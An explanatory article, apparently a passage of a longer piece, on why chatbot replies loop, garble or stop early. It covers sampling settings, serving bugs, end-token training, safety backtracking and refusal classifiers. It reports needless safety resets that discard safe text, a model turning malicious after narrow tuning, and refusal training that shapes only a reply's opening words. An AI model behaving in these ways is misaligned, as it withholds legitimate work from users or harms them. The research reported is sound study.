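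A high temperature can undo the protection that top-p sampling gives against wrong tokens. If the right token has a probability of 0.999 and 10,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally, a temperature of $T = 1.5$ raises the wrong tokens' combined share to about 18%. A top-p of 0.9 applied afterwards then keeps thousands of them, because the right token's probability has fallen to 0.82 and the software adds tokens until the total reaches 0.9. At $T = 0.7$, the wrong tokens' combined share falls to about one in a million.

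### How repetition traps a reply

Greedy decoding avoids the tail altogether by always choosing the most probable token. In the GPT-2 experiment, 73.7% of greedy passages ended in a loop, with a phrase repeating at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts and 0.36% of passages generated with top-p at 0.95. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, produced loops in 8.9% of passages.

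The researchers suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing regularly includes slightly surprising words. A text made only of the most likely words has little to break a pattern once it forms. They also found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, became more probable with each repetition.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The study's models, which reason before they answer, gave a lot of attention to the most recent tokens. Once those tokens were all copies of the same passage, attention to them rose further, and so did the probability of another copy.

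It is less clear why models copy in the first place. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two types of explanation: repetition in the training text, and circuits inside the trained network that copy earlier passages. Both may be right, since the paper also cites evidence that the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether copying circuits form. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that more than one mechanism keeps repetition going. It cites research in which models, especially smaller ones, fell back on repetition when uncertain what came next.

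Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied why a model that has started repeating itself can't stop. Suppose a line of ten tokens has already repeated several times, and each token of the next copy has a probability of 0.99. If the software draws from the full distribution, the chance of another complete copy is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The chance of ten more copies is about 37%, so most such loops would end before completing ten more copies.

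Setting top-p to 0.9 keeps out gibberish, but it also discards every alternative to a repeated token whose probability is 0.9 or above. The chance of another copy then becomes exactly 1. As long as the probabilities stay that high, the loop runs until the reply reaches its length cap.

Lowering the temperature makes the trap easier to fall into. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before the top-p cutoff, the cutoff eliminates the alternatives once one token's original probability reaches about 0.82. Anthropic says Claude's top-p is typically 0.99 or 0.999, which keeps alternatives available for longer.

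Chen and Wang tested this on 11 openly available models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, giving them sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, the models could not have left the loop at any point in the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model. With full sampling, this happened for none of the texts. These tests used text that was already repeating, so they don't measure how often loops start. In ordinary use, prompts for prose led to loops in 0% of replies from Qwen3-4B and 7% from Llama-3.1-8B, while prompts for structured output led to loops in 21% and 16%, respectively.

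Many people who run models on their own computers use DRY, a setting that penalises tokens that would continue a repeat of earlier text, with a larger penalty for longer repeats. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of repeated tokens at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. The count restarts often in role-play, which, like structured output, is full of these marks, because speech goes in quotation marks and actions often go between asterisks.

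DRY stops counting a repeated stretch of text at certain marks, such as quotation marks. If a scene keeps repeating *"No," she said*, the longest stretch DRY can count is about three tokens, so its default penalty divides the odds of the repeated token by at most 2.2. If a loop contains an unbroken stretch of eight tokens, the maximum is almost half a million. In Chen and Wang's tests, 61% of trapped loops whose longest stretch was six tokens stayed trapped under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those whose longest stretch was eight.

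They added a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, this reduced the number of loops from 167 under DRY alone to 34, and the number that ran to the length cap from 150 to zero. But such penalties can also make output worse. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because correct reasoning often requires repetition, as does a song with a refrain.

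Looping has also become more common again in models that reason before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, generating 20 answers per problem at each temperature. It counted an answer as looping if the same long run of text appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3, a small model, looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model it was trained to imitate looped in only 4%.

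The researchers trace this gap to errors in what the smaller model learned. Suppose the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier point 30% of the time. If the smaller model can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, the best it can do is split the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the earlier point still has 30%, which makes it the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

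A story could stall in the same way. A plot can move forward in many directions, and a small model may be unable to tell which fit, but it can always easily write another sentence about the rain. No one has shown that this happens, and Pipis and colleagues found that several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped very little. Raising the temperature removed most of the reasoning models' loops, but the smaller models still needed much longer answers than their teachers. The extra randomness got them out of loops without making the right step more probable.

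### What fine-tuning can break

The GPT-2 run without a KL penalty, which wrote "These These These", remains the clearest case of tuning that led to gibberish. The damage in later cases has been harder to see. Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o and other models on answers containing insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their finding that the models also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling replies to unrelated prompts. Models tuned on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching purposes, did not.

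Another group of researchers repeated the GPT-4o tuning and doubted that the model had turned malicious. The tuned model sometimes answered questions about religion as a believer, using phrases such as "as a Muslim, I". It returned nothing when asked a question about sex. When the researchers replaced the system prompt with a single space, it often returned nothing to other prompts too, although the original GPT-4o always answered. They also collected 100 replies from each model and asked the original GPT-4o whether a person or a language model had probably written them. It rated the tuned model's replies as far more likely to be human. The researchers concluded that tuning had undone much of the training that makes GPT-4o a controlled and consistent chatbot, leaving something closer to a base model.

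Some readers took this to mean that the tuned model was mostly incoherent, not malevolent. Members of the original team objected. They had already reported that all the tuned models, including the one tuned on secure code, were less coherent than GPT-4o, and had claimed only that the insecure-code model misbehaved more often than the controls. They added that this model explained photosynthesis normally and had written more than 100 coherent stories about time travel, many of which praised Hitler or had the hero murder Einstein. The team had selected those stories for being malicious but had not filtered them for coherence.

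The original team has the stronger argument. Tuning on secure code also made the models less coherent but did not produce the malicious replies, so lost coherence can't fully explain them. Sounding like a person also doesn't make a reply incoherent. But nobody disputed that narrow tuning made the models less coherent, even when the examples were harmless.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly. The most advanced models rarely did, but narrowly tuned ones often took incompatible positions on AI safety and on what they could observe about themselves. This problem is harder to notice than garbled text because each answer may read well on its own. For example, a companion chatbot with this fault could fluently describe a different childhood in every conversation.

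Tuning also narrows the range of a model's writing. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* starts from the common complaint that ChatGPT tells only a handful of jokes. It measures variety in both next-token probabilities and finished outputs, and finds that training on example answers and training on rewards affect the two measures differently.

A narrower distribution could help or harm coherence. It leaves less probability in the tail, so the model should pick unlikely words less often. But a word that already has a high probability needs fewer repetitions to reach the top-p threshold and trap the reply in a loop. Chen and Wang found low loop rates for prose, which suggests that this second effect is usually small in tuned models, although they didn't test it directly.

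### Losing the thread in a long conversation

Long conversations can also make a model less accurate, a problem known as context rot. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* describes several findings. A 2023 Stanford paper found that models were poor at recalling facts from the middle of a conversation. In 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois and Amazon found that models lost more information towards the end of longer conversations. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that advanced models missed a subtly dangerous action up to 30 times more often if it came near the end of a long interaction, though spotting a dangerous action is a very different task from continuing a story.

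In fiction, this kind of failure would mostly produce continuity errors. For example, a character who drowned in the second chapter might be alive in the ninth. Such text is fluent but false, so it isn't strictly incoherent, though a reader may well say the story has stopped making sense.

Some providers also use compaction, which automatically replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the drowning, the character can return even though the model used everything in its input correctly. Telling these two explanations apart requires seeing the exact text the model received.

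### When the servers are at fault

A large chatbot runs on many specialised chips, and software divides the calculations among them, combines the results and draws each token. A fault anywhere in this process can garble the output even if the model itself is sound.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to a newly introduced optimisation. Language models represent each token as a number. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the programs that do the arithmetic returned incorrect results at the step where the model chooses these numbers. The software then converted the wrong numbers into words. Tokens with neighbouring numbers needn't have related meanings, so even a small numerical error can put an unrelated word into a sentence.

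OpenAI's explanation, that the model chose "slightly wrong numbers", is rather loose. It could mean that the probabilities were wrong or that the software picked the wrong tokens from correct probabilities. Either would produce incoherent text. During the incident, some Reddit users suspected the temperature setting, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. One noted that output becomes "almost completely unstable" above 1.5. The guess was sensible, because a high temperature can produce similar text, but OpenAI found a different cause.

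Three overlapping bugs caused Claude's problems in August and September 2025, and the overlap made them hard to tell apart. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one person could get bad replies throughout a conversation while another noticed nothing. Anthropic says these replies were worse than usual, but doesn't say they were gibberish.

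A second bug corrupted the text itself. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A change meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. Normal sampling then sometimes picked that token, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Top-p sampling didn't prevent this because it removes only low-probability tokens. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

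The remaining bug dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. As a result, two steps could rank different tokens as the most probable.

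In a simplified version, one step computes the highest token probability as 0.5012 and uses it as the cutoff, but another step has rounded the same probability to 0.5. The most likely token therefore falls below the cutoff and is removed. If that token had a probability of 0.999, removing it would leave only unreliable, low-probability tokens.

Anthropic added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to deal with the underlying mismatch and removed the workaround, which it believed was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed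 the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It fixed the bug by switching to an exact method.

Much less is known about what happened to Grok, xAI's chatbot, in August 2026. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* relays a TechCrunch report about a user who asked for a PDF and got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Users first noticed the problem in Grok Lite on the morning of 19 August. According to Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026), it seemed to affect only direct queries on Grok's website, not the Grok account on X. TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* adds that replies typically began sensibly and then became incoherent.

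The public explanation gave no specific cause. The official Grok account called the word salad "a rare temporary generation glitch", said that the status page showed no incidents, and advised people to start a new chat or regenerate the reply. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) treats this as a company statement, but Gizmodo notes that the account is a chatbot, and a chatbot is a poor source on why it malfunctioned. TecnoAndroid reports that xAI released no technical details. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault.

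The trouble seemed limited to one website, so a serving fault is a reasonable guess. A bad update to Grok Lite's model would fit equally well if the account on X runs on a different model. The sensible openings don't help decide between these two explanations, since a reply can also start well and then collapse as sampling errors build up.

### Testing whether the prompt mattered

A server fault can produce nonsense in response to a prompt like "write whatever you like", even though the user will naturally suspect the prompt. The people who reported Grok's word salad had asked for things like a PDF, and the stray characters in Claude's replies appeared in answers to ordinary questions. If a server fault affects 1% of requests at random, it also affects about 1% of the creative ones.

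Creative prompts can also seem to cause incoherence just because they produce longer answers. Suppose a fault garbles one token in 10,000, whatever the subject. It would then appear in about 0.1% of ten-token factual answers but almost 5% of 500-token stories. Stories would fail roughly 50 times as often, even though the prompt affected only the length.

A fair test of whether creative prompts cause incoherence would compare a story prompt with one that asks for an equally long factual text, such as a 300-word explanation of how canal locks work. The tester would alternate the two prompts during the same hours, because servers change from day to day, and start a new conversation each time, because any earlier nonsense would otherwise be part of the input. If 12 of 200 stories and only 1 of 200 explanations broke down, the prompt would probably matter, since chance alone would produce a difference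 that large less than 0.5% of the time. If the numbers were 6 and 5, the test would give no reason to think the prompt was responsible.

Regenerating the reply once, as the Grok account advised, is sensible for a user who just wants an answer, but the result is little help in finding the cause. If the prompt produced gibberish 5% of the time, a single retry would be coherent 95% of the time. Gibberish from an unlucky draw or from Anthropic's batch-size bug would usually disappear on a retry too.

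Further repeat tests can separate the remaining causes:

- To check for a serving fault, the tester can send the same prompts to the same model through another provider. Claude's stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service, so a comparison with Amazon's or Google's would have exposed the problem.
- To check the sampling settings, a developer can lower the temperature on models that allow it. Stray words should become rarer, while loops may become more common.
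- To study a loop, the tester can cut the reply just before the repetition starts and generate many continuations from there, with the same model and with a different one. When Pipis and colleagues did this with one of OpenThinker3's looping answers, the larger model continued from the same point without getting stuck.
- To check for damage from fine-tuning, the tester needs the model from before the tuning, running on the same software. The fault should show up on every server and persist for as long as the tuned model is in use.

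Outsiders can run the last of these tests only on models whose earlier versions are public. They also can't see which server produced a reply, which is often the quickest clue to a serving fault. The companies can, but they may have trouble examining the broken text. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not reported, and the company says this slowed its search for the bugs.

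## When the model stops itself

A reply can also break off when the servers are working properly. The model may produce its end token too early, start refusing halfway through a scene, or get stuck correcting a mistake. Some versions of Claude can also close a whole conversation.

### How a model learns where to end

In fine-tuning, every complete example reply has an end token after its last word, and the model learns to predict that token like any other. If the examples usually end after three paragraphs, the end token becomes likely at that point, even if the story is unfinished.

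As with rare bad tokens, a small chance of stopping adds up over a long text. If a model has a 2% chance of producing the end token after each of the first 24 sentences of a 25-sentence story, it would stop early about 38% of the time.

Those stories would at least end with a complete sentence, but a model could learn to stop mid-sentence if a developer cut long training replies to fit a size limit and put an end token after the cut. This follows from how the training works, though experiments on early endings have mostly used short examples rather than truncated ones.

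In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of short training examples on output length. They took 180,000 example conversations and made three versions of the set, leaving out examples with replies longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They fine-tuned the same base model on each version, then asked for articles of up to 4,000 words. The longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The 1,000-word version kept 98% of the examples and the 2,000-word version kept 99.9%, so about 3,400 extra examples were enough to double the model's maximum output length.

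The models could write more than they did. GPT-4o stopped at around 2,000 words no matter how long an article Bai and colleagues requested, but it reached about 20,000 when their software planned the piece and asked for one paragraph at a time. They also raised the limit to more than 10,000 words in models they trained themselves, by adding 6,000 long examples to the fine-tuning data.

Newer models write much longer stories. *Lost in Stories* (2026) gives an average length of 1,241 words for GPT-4o, 8,929 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9,050 for GPT-5. But some models still write less than asked, even when the target is short. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to write fewer than 400 words when asked for a 500-word story, so the researchers added an instruction not to do this.

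The problem is clearest when models are asked for very long documents. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly 2024 and 2025 models on requests for novels, diaries and other documents with up to 500 sections, running each request five times. Every model failed when the request went beyond 50 sections. Asked for 100, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two, with a total of 176 words. Some models stopped partway through with a closing line such as "I hope these sections are helpful."

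He and colleagues suggest that such sign-offs happen when the input exceeds its length limit and the original instructions drop out. That can't be why Claude stopped after 176 words. A simpler explanation is that it learned to stop at a familiar length, which fits the results in *LongWriter*.

Their remedy sets the probability of the end token to zero until the last section begins. It also blocks common sign-off phrases and makes the next section's title more likely once the current section is long enough. With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 15,651 words on average instead of 445, against a target of about 20,000, and its score for story quality stayed at 86.7%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of blocking the end token, because the added titles also kept the model writing. The abstract mistakenly reports a 148% gain over the base model. That figure matches the comparison with a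 model from *LongWriter*, which averaged 6,320 words.

Research on other kinds of model has found the same weakness. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites a study of machine translation in which training the end token like any other token made short outputs too probable. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) describes an extreme case in diffusion language models, which fill in a reply of fixed maximum length instead of writing it from left to right. Their developers used the end token both to end replies and to fill the unused space after them, so the training data contained far too many end tokens. One such model, LLaDA, gave shorter answers when the maximum length was increased, and sometimes wrote almost nothing.

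Training can also make the end token too rare. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) studied student models that learn to match the probabilities of a teacher model. A model may have several end tokens, such as one for the end of a document and another for the end of a conversational turn. If the teacher gives a higher probability to one that the student rarely samples, training can suppress the end token the student normally uses, and its replies become too long.

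### Why refusals usually come first

A typical safety training example pairs a harmful request with a reply that refuses in its opening words. A model can learn to imitate such examples by changing its probabilities for only the first few tokens. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that safety training often does little more than this. The model has seen few examples of a reply that begins by agreeing and then stops, and once it has begun to agree, the text already written makes it likely to continue.

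An early refusal works well when a request is plainly harmful from the start. It is less useful in fiction, because a request like "let's play a scene" gives no reason to refuse, and the scene may not break the provider's rules until the tenth paragraph. A careful opening also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the text will be careful. DeepSeek-V3, for example, told Lai it would keep things respectful and then wrote seductive text.

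Outright refusals of ordinary fiction have become very rare. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models 10,272 prompts each, based on published short stories. The models refused 24 of the 51,360 requests, or about one in 2,100. That count doesn't include stories in which a model changed course partway through.

To make models safer later in a reply, researchers began to fine-tune them on replies that start badly and then turn into a refusal. This method, known as course correction, doesn't remove the bad start, so the reader sees the unwanted passage and then the apology that interrupts it.

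### Discarding a bad start

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to backtrack, which means abandoning text already written and resuming from an earlier point. With this method, a model discards the whole bad start and always restarts from the beginning of the reply.

They started with prompts that each had a safe reply and an unsafe one. They cut the unsafe reply at random points until a safety classifier judged the part before the cut to be unsafe. The model then received the prompt and this unsafe opening as input, and learned to continue with a special RESET token followed by the safe reply. It also learned to give the safe reply straight away. For a prompt $x$, unsafe opening $u$ and safe reply $y^+$, this stage of training minimises the average of

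$$-\log p(\text{RESET}, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The unsafe opening appears only to the right of the bar, as input, so the training never rewards the model for writing it.

This stage had little effect by itself, and Llama-3-8B then used the RESET token in only 0.2% of its replies to harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a stage that trains on pairs of replies, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better reply opened unsafely, reset and then answered safely, while the worse one completed the unsafe reply. In others, the better reply was safe, while the worse one opened safely, reset and then became unsafe. After the added stage, Llama used RESET in 49.9% of its replies to harmful prompts.

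When the model produces RESET, the software removes that token and everything before it from the reply. The reader sees only what comes after, which may be a refusal or a safer answer. The removed text stays in the model's input while it writes the new reply, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can help the model avoid the same problem.

According to the abstract, unsafe replies from Llama-3-8B fell from 6.1% to 1.5% with backtracking. The detailed results, from 1,033 harmful prompts, show a slightly smaller improvement, with a rate of 5.2% or 5.3% without backtracking, depending on the training stage. In those results, 6.1% is the rate for a different model, Gemma-2-2B, after backtracking training, so the abstract may contain the wrong number. The reduction is large either way, and it was larger still with random sampling at a temperature of 1, where backtracking cut the rate from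 14.4% to 2.8%.

The training did not clearly reduce helpfulness. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions scored out of ten, Llama rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma fell from 5.20 to 4.96. In tests on harmful prompts, readers waited about one second longer on average for the first word that was not later discarded.

Many of the resets were probably unnecessary. Llama reset in about half of its replies to harmful prompts, although the ordinary version had answered only about 5% of them unsafely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discarded safe text. The models almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety, but a love scene close to a provider's limit is harder to judge than an ordinary question.

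### Replacing only the offending passage

Starting again is wasteful if the problem is one sentence on the fourth page of a story. BSAFE trains a model to mark the offending passage, repeat it, write a replacement and continue from there. The model can use a different marker for each kind of violation, so a provider of a service for adults could reduce corrections for sexual content without reducing those for hate speech.

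Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE on 100 replies that began helpfully and then turned harmful, and measured how often Gemma 2 9B continued the harmful text. It did so in 52% of cases with ordinary tuning, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The comparison favours BSAFE somewhat, because the test replies followed the same pattern as its training data. But the rate also fell on a separate set of 300 harmful prompts, from 61.0% with ordinary tuning to 5.7% with BSAFE.

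BSAFE hardly changed the models' mathematics scores, which Sel and colleagues took as evidence that it didn't make them less useful. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), found a problem that the mathematics tests had missed. When another model compared replies to general chat prompts, those from a model trained on BSAFE-style data beat those from an ordinarily tuned model only 28.2% of the time. The new method inserts harmful passages into good replies that the model has written itself, and with this data the win rate was 49.4%. That comparison is much more relevant to creative writing than a mathematics score.

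The February 2026 method also replaces the repeated passage with a short command to go back a stated number of tokens. The software deletes that many tokens from the visible text, and the reply continues. This saved about 73 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE. A small delay in displaying the text would let the software make most corrections before the reader saw the deleted words.

After training on examples, the model practised on its own replies and received a reward for each. A safe reply without backtracking earned 1, and an unsafe one earned −1. A necessary and successful correction earned 1, a failed correction −0.2, and an unnecessary one −0.5. These values determine how the method treats borderline text. Suppose a passage has a probability $q$ of breaking the rules, the rest of the reply is safe, and any correction would succeed. The average rewards are

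$$\text{backtrack: } q - 0.5(1-q) = 1.5q - 0.5 \qquad \text{carry on: } -q + (1-q) = 1 - 2q$$

Backtracking earns more when $q$ is above $3/7$, or about 43%. A model trained to the optimum would therefore delete some passages that were slightly more likely than not to be acceptable.

On harmful questions from a collection of real chats, ordinarily tuned models gave unsafe replies 24% to 28% of the time. Training on the new examples reduced this to 14% to 17%, and the reward training reduced it to 1% or 2%. In one comparison, the unsafe rate rose from 1% to 7% when the researchers prevented backtracking in the middle of replies. Sexually explicit content was among the harder categories. In a test where harmful text appeared partway through a reply, the trained models avoided continuing it in 92% to 94% of sexually explicit cases, compared with 96% to 98% for hate speech.

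*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to correct itself even earlier, in the reasoning before the visible reply. During training, a second model checks this reasoning and finds the point where it first becomes unsafe. The training software stores the reasoning up to that point, later restarts the model from there, and rewards it if the final reply is safe. To discourage needless refusals, the software rewards replies to harmless requests only if they are safe and answer the request.

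For Qwen3-8B, the share of safe replies to prompts designed to get around safety training rose from 56.0% to 95.1%, compared with 82.8% under ordinary reward training without the stored failures. The model answered slightly fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, 96.4% instead of 98.8%. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose from 60.0% to 62.3%.

These percentages come from different models and tests, so they don't show which method is safest. The methods would also affect a story differently. Suppose a user asks for a scene between two violinists sheltering from a storm, on a service that forbids explicit sex. The model writes "Mara put down her violin and kissed him, and" and then begins an explicit description. The table shows invented results.

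| Method | What the reader is left with |
|---|---|
| Course correction | "Mara put down her violin and kissed him, and I'm sorry, I can't continue this scene." Some explicit words may also remain before the apology. |
| RESET | "I can't write an explicit scene, but I could end it with the kiss." The story's opening is gone. |
| BSAFE | "Mara put down her violin and kissed him, and the thunder covered every other sound." |
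| Going back a stated number of tokens | The same rewritten sentence as with BSAFE, produced with fewer hidden tokens. |
| Self-ReSET | A scene that ends with the kiss, because the model changed its plan before the visible reply began. |

If the provider displays text immediately, a reader might also see words disappear from the screen under the three methods that delete text.

Researchers at Meta worked on RESET, and researchers at Google worked on BSAFE and its successor, but their papers don't describe any use of this training in a product. No company appears to have confirmed using it in a deployed chatbot. A mid-sentence refusal is therefore weak evidence of this training. A streaming classifier can interrupt a reply in a similar way, and a model without this training may occasionally apologize partway through a reply.

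### Loops of self-correction

A model can also interrupt itself over a harmless request. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse emoji. In September 2025, people noticed that asking ChatGPT for one could set off a series of failed attempts. The chatbot would say that the emoji existed, print a fish or a horse, then apologise and try again, sometimes dozens of times.

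In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, the programmer Theia Vogel (2025) examined Llama 3.3 70B with a technique that translates the activity in a model's middle layers into the tokens it most resembles. The results suggested that the model was combining "seahorse" with "emoji", just as it would combine "fish" with "emoji" to produce the real fish symbol. In her explanation, the last step has to choose an existing token, so the model produces a similar emoji instead. Once that emoji is part of its input, the model can detect the mistake and is likely to produce an apology and another attempt.

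This explanation fits both the wrong symbols and the apologies. The evidence is better for the wrong symbols, because Vogel could observe the combination inside the model, while the account of the loop is mostly an inference from the text. The explanation also doesn't account for why some models stop retrying sooner than others. If each failure leads to another attempt with probability $r$, the average number of attempts is $1/(1-r)$, which is two when $r = 0.5$ and 20 when $r = 0.95$. A modest difference in how readily a model stops retrying could therefore greatly change the length of the loop.

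Seahorse loops differ from the repetition loops that top-p sampling can make hard to escape, because the model keeps producing new symbols and wordings instead of copying a passage exactly. A creative prompt could cause something similar by asking for text the model can recognise but not produce, such as a long palindrome about a harbour. The model might write a line, identify that it isn't a palindrome, and start again. This is plausible, but the seahorse case doesn't show how often it happens.

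### When Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The company's announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), presents this mainly as a precaution for the model's welfare. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown what the company called "a pattern of apparent distress" when users persistently asked for harmful content, such as sexual content involving minors or information that would enable large-scale violence.

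Under Anthropic's conditions, Claude should end a conversation only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect it have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains, or when the user asks it to. It should not do so if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Anthropic expected the vast majority of people never to encounter this, even when discussing highly controversial subjects.

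After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it, but can immediately start another chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Other conversations are unaffected. Under these rules, a single request for a love scene should lead to a reply or a refusal, not a closed chat. If a harmless ghost story breaks off after "She unfolded the letter, read the first line, and" but the user can still type "continue", Claude has not ended the conversation.

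## When a filter or limit stops the model

Typing "continue" also works after the simplest outside interruption, when a reply reaches a length limit. Programs outside the model can also stop a reply because of its content. Some services run a classifier on the text as the model writes it, and some check the finished reply. The chat app then determines how much of the text stays on the screen.

### Length limits

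A developer who uses a model through a provider's API can limit the number of tokens in each reply. A reply that reaches the limit stops there, even mid-sentence. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to add a notice that the text is incomplete or to ask the model to continue. If an app does neither, the reader isn't told why the reply stopped.

Several of Anthropic's sample programs set the limit at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 600 words of English. That is plenty for a sample whose only message is "Hello!", but a storytelling app with the same limit would cut off any longer story.

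The limit can also include text that readers never see. OpenAI, for example, counts a model's hidden reasoning towards the limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a model that uses 1,700 to plan a ghost story has 300 left, or about 180 words, for the story.

Long conversations run into another limit, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once. The window has to hold both the conversation so far and the new reply, so there is less room for the reply as a role-play goes on. Newer Claude models return the code "model_context_window_exceeded" when a reply fills the window, but to the reader it looks the same as a reply cut off by any other length limit.

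### A classifier that reads along

Most chat apps stream replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A streaming classifier checks the same text and can end the reply at any point. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's interface has reported this with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The sample response on that page breaks off after "Hello..".

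The app determines what the reader sees next. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text, and Anthropic also suggests that they write their own message for users. An app that does neither would leave a fragment such as "She unfolded the letter, read the first line, and" on the screen. Developers can easily overlook the refusal because it arrives as a successful response, which a system that only counts errors will miss. If Claude itself declines a request, the reader instead gets an ordinary message saying so.

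In October 2025, the documented response from Anthropic's interface for these stops contained only the code "refusal", with no category or explanation. The response now has fields for both, though they stay empty if the refusal doesn't fit a named category.

After a refusal, the developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, presumably because the classifier keeps flagging the same passage in the input. In a role-play, the chatbot would seem broken, because every "continue" would produce another refusal. Anthropic's sample program clears the entire history, which lets the chat resume but also removes the plot and characters from the model's input.

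### When another model finishes the story

Anthropic now also lets developers switch on a fallback, in which a second Claude model takes over a refused request. If the refusal comes partway through a streamed reply, the text already sent stays and the second model continues from there. If the app doesn't stream, the interface drops the partial text and the second model starts again.

If a different model takes over halfway through a story, a reader who doesn't know about the switch could reasonably mistake the result for persona drift or incoherence. The second model receives the visible text but not the first model's hidden reasoning. If that reasoning made the lighthouse keeper the murderer and the text hadn't yet hinted at it, the second model would continue the story without that plan. The narrator's voice might change too.

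The switch usually lasts for more than one reply. The interface records which model took over and sends later requests in that conversation directly to it for about an hour.

People who use Claude's own apps see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The app then stays on the second model until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to another model.

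### Whether a love scene would trigger it

Whether Anthropic's classifiers can explain an interrupted love scene depends on what they look for. The documentation lists four specific categories: cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. A fifth, "general_harms", covers any other area of Anthropic's usage policy. In June 2026, an Anthropic guide listed only three of the current four specific categories. Neither list names sexual content, and neither does the help article for app users.

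A classifier could still stop a sexual scene under "general_harms" or without giving any category. Anthropic doesn't say which policy areas "general_harms" includes, but it probably covers sexual content involving minors and not a kiss between two adults. If a love scene breaks off on Claude and the stop reason isn't "refusal", a length limit or an early end token is a better first guess than a classifier.

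A thriller is probably more likely to be cut off than a romance. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in biology and cybersecurity can trigger its classifiers, so a scene in which a virologist explains her experiments to a detective might trigger them when a bedroom scene would not. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the app's memory of earlier chats. A harmless bedtime story could be cut off because of a document attached to the conversation.

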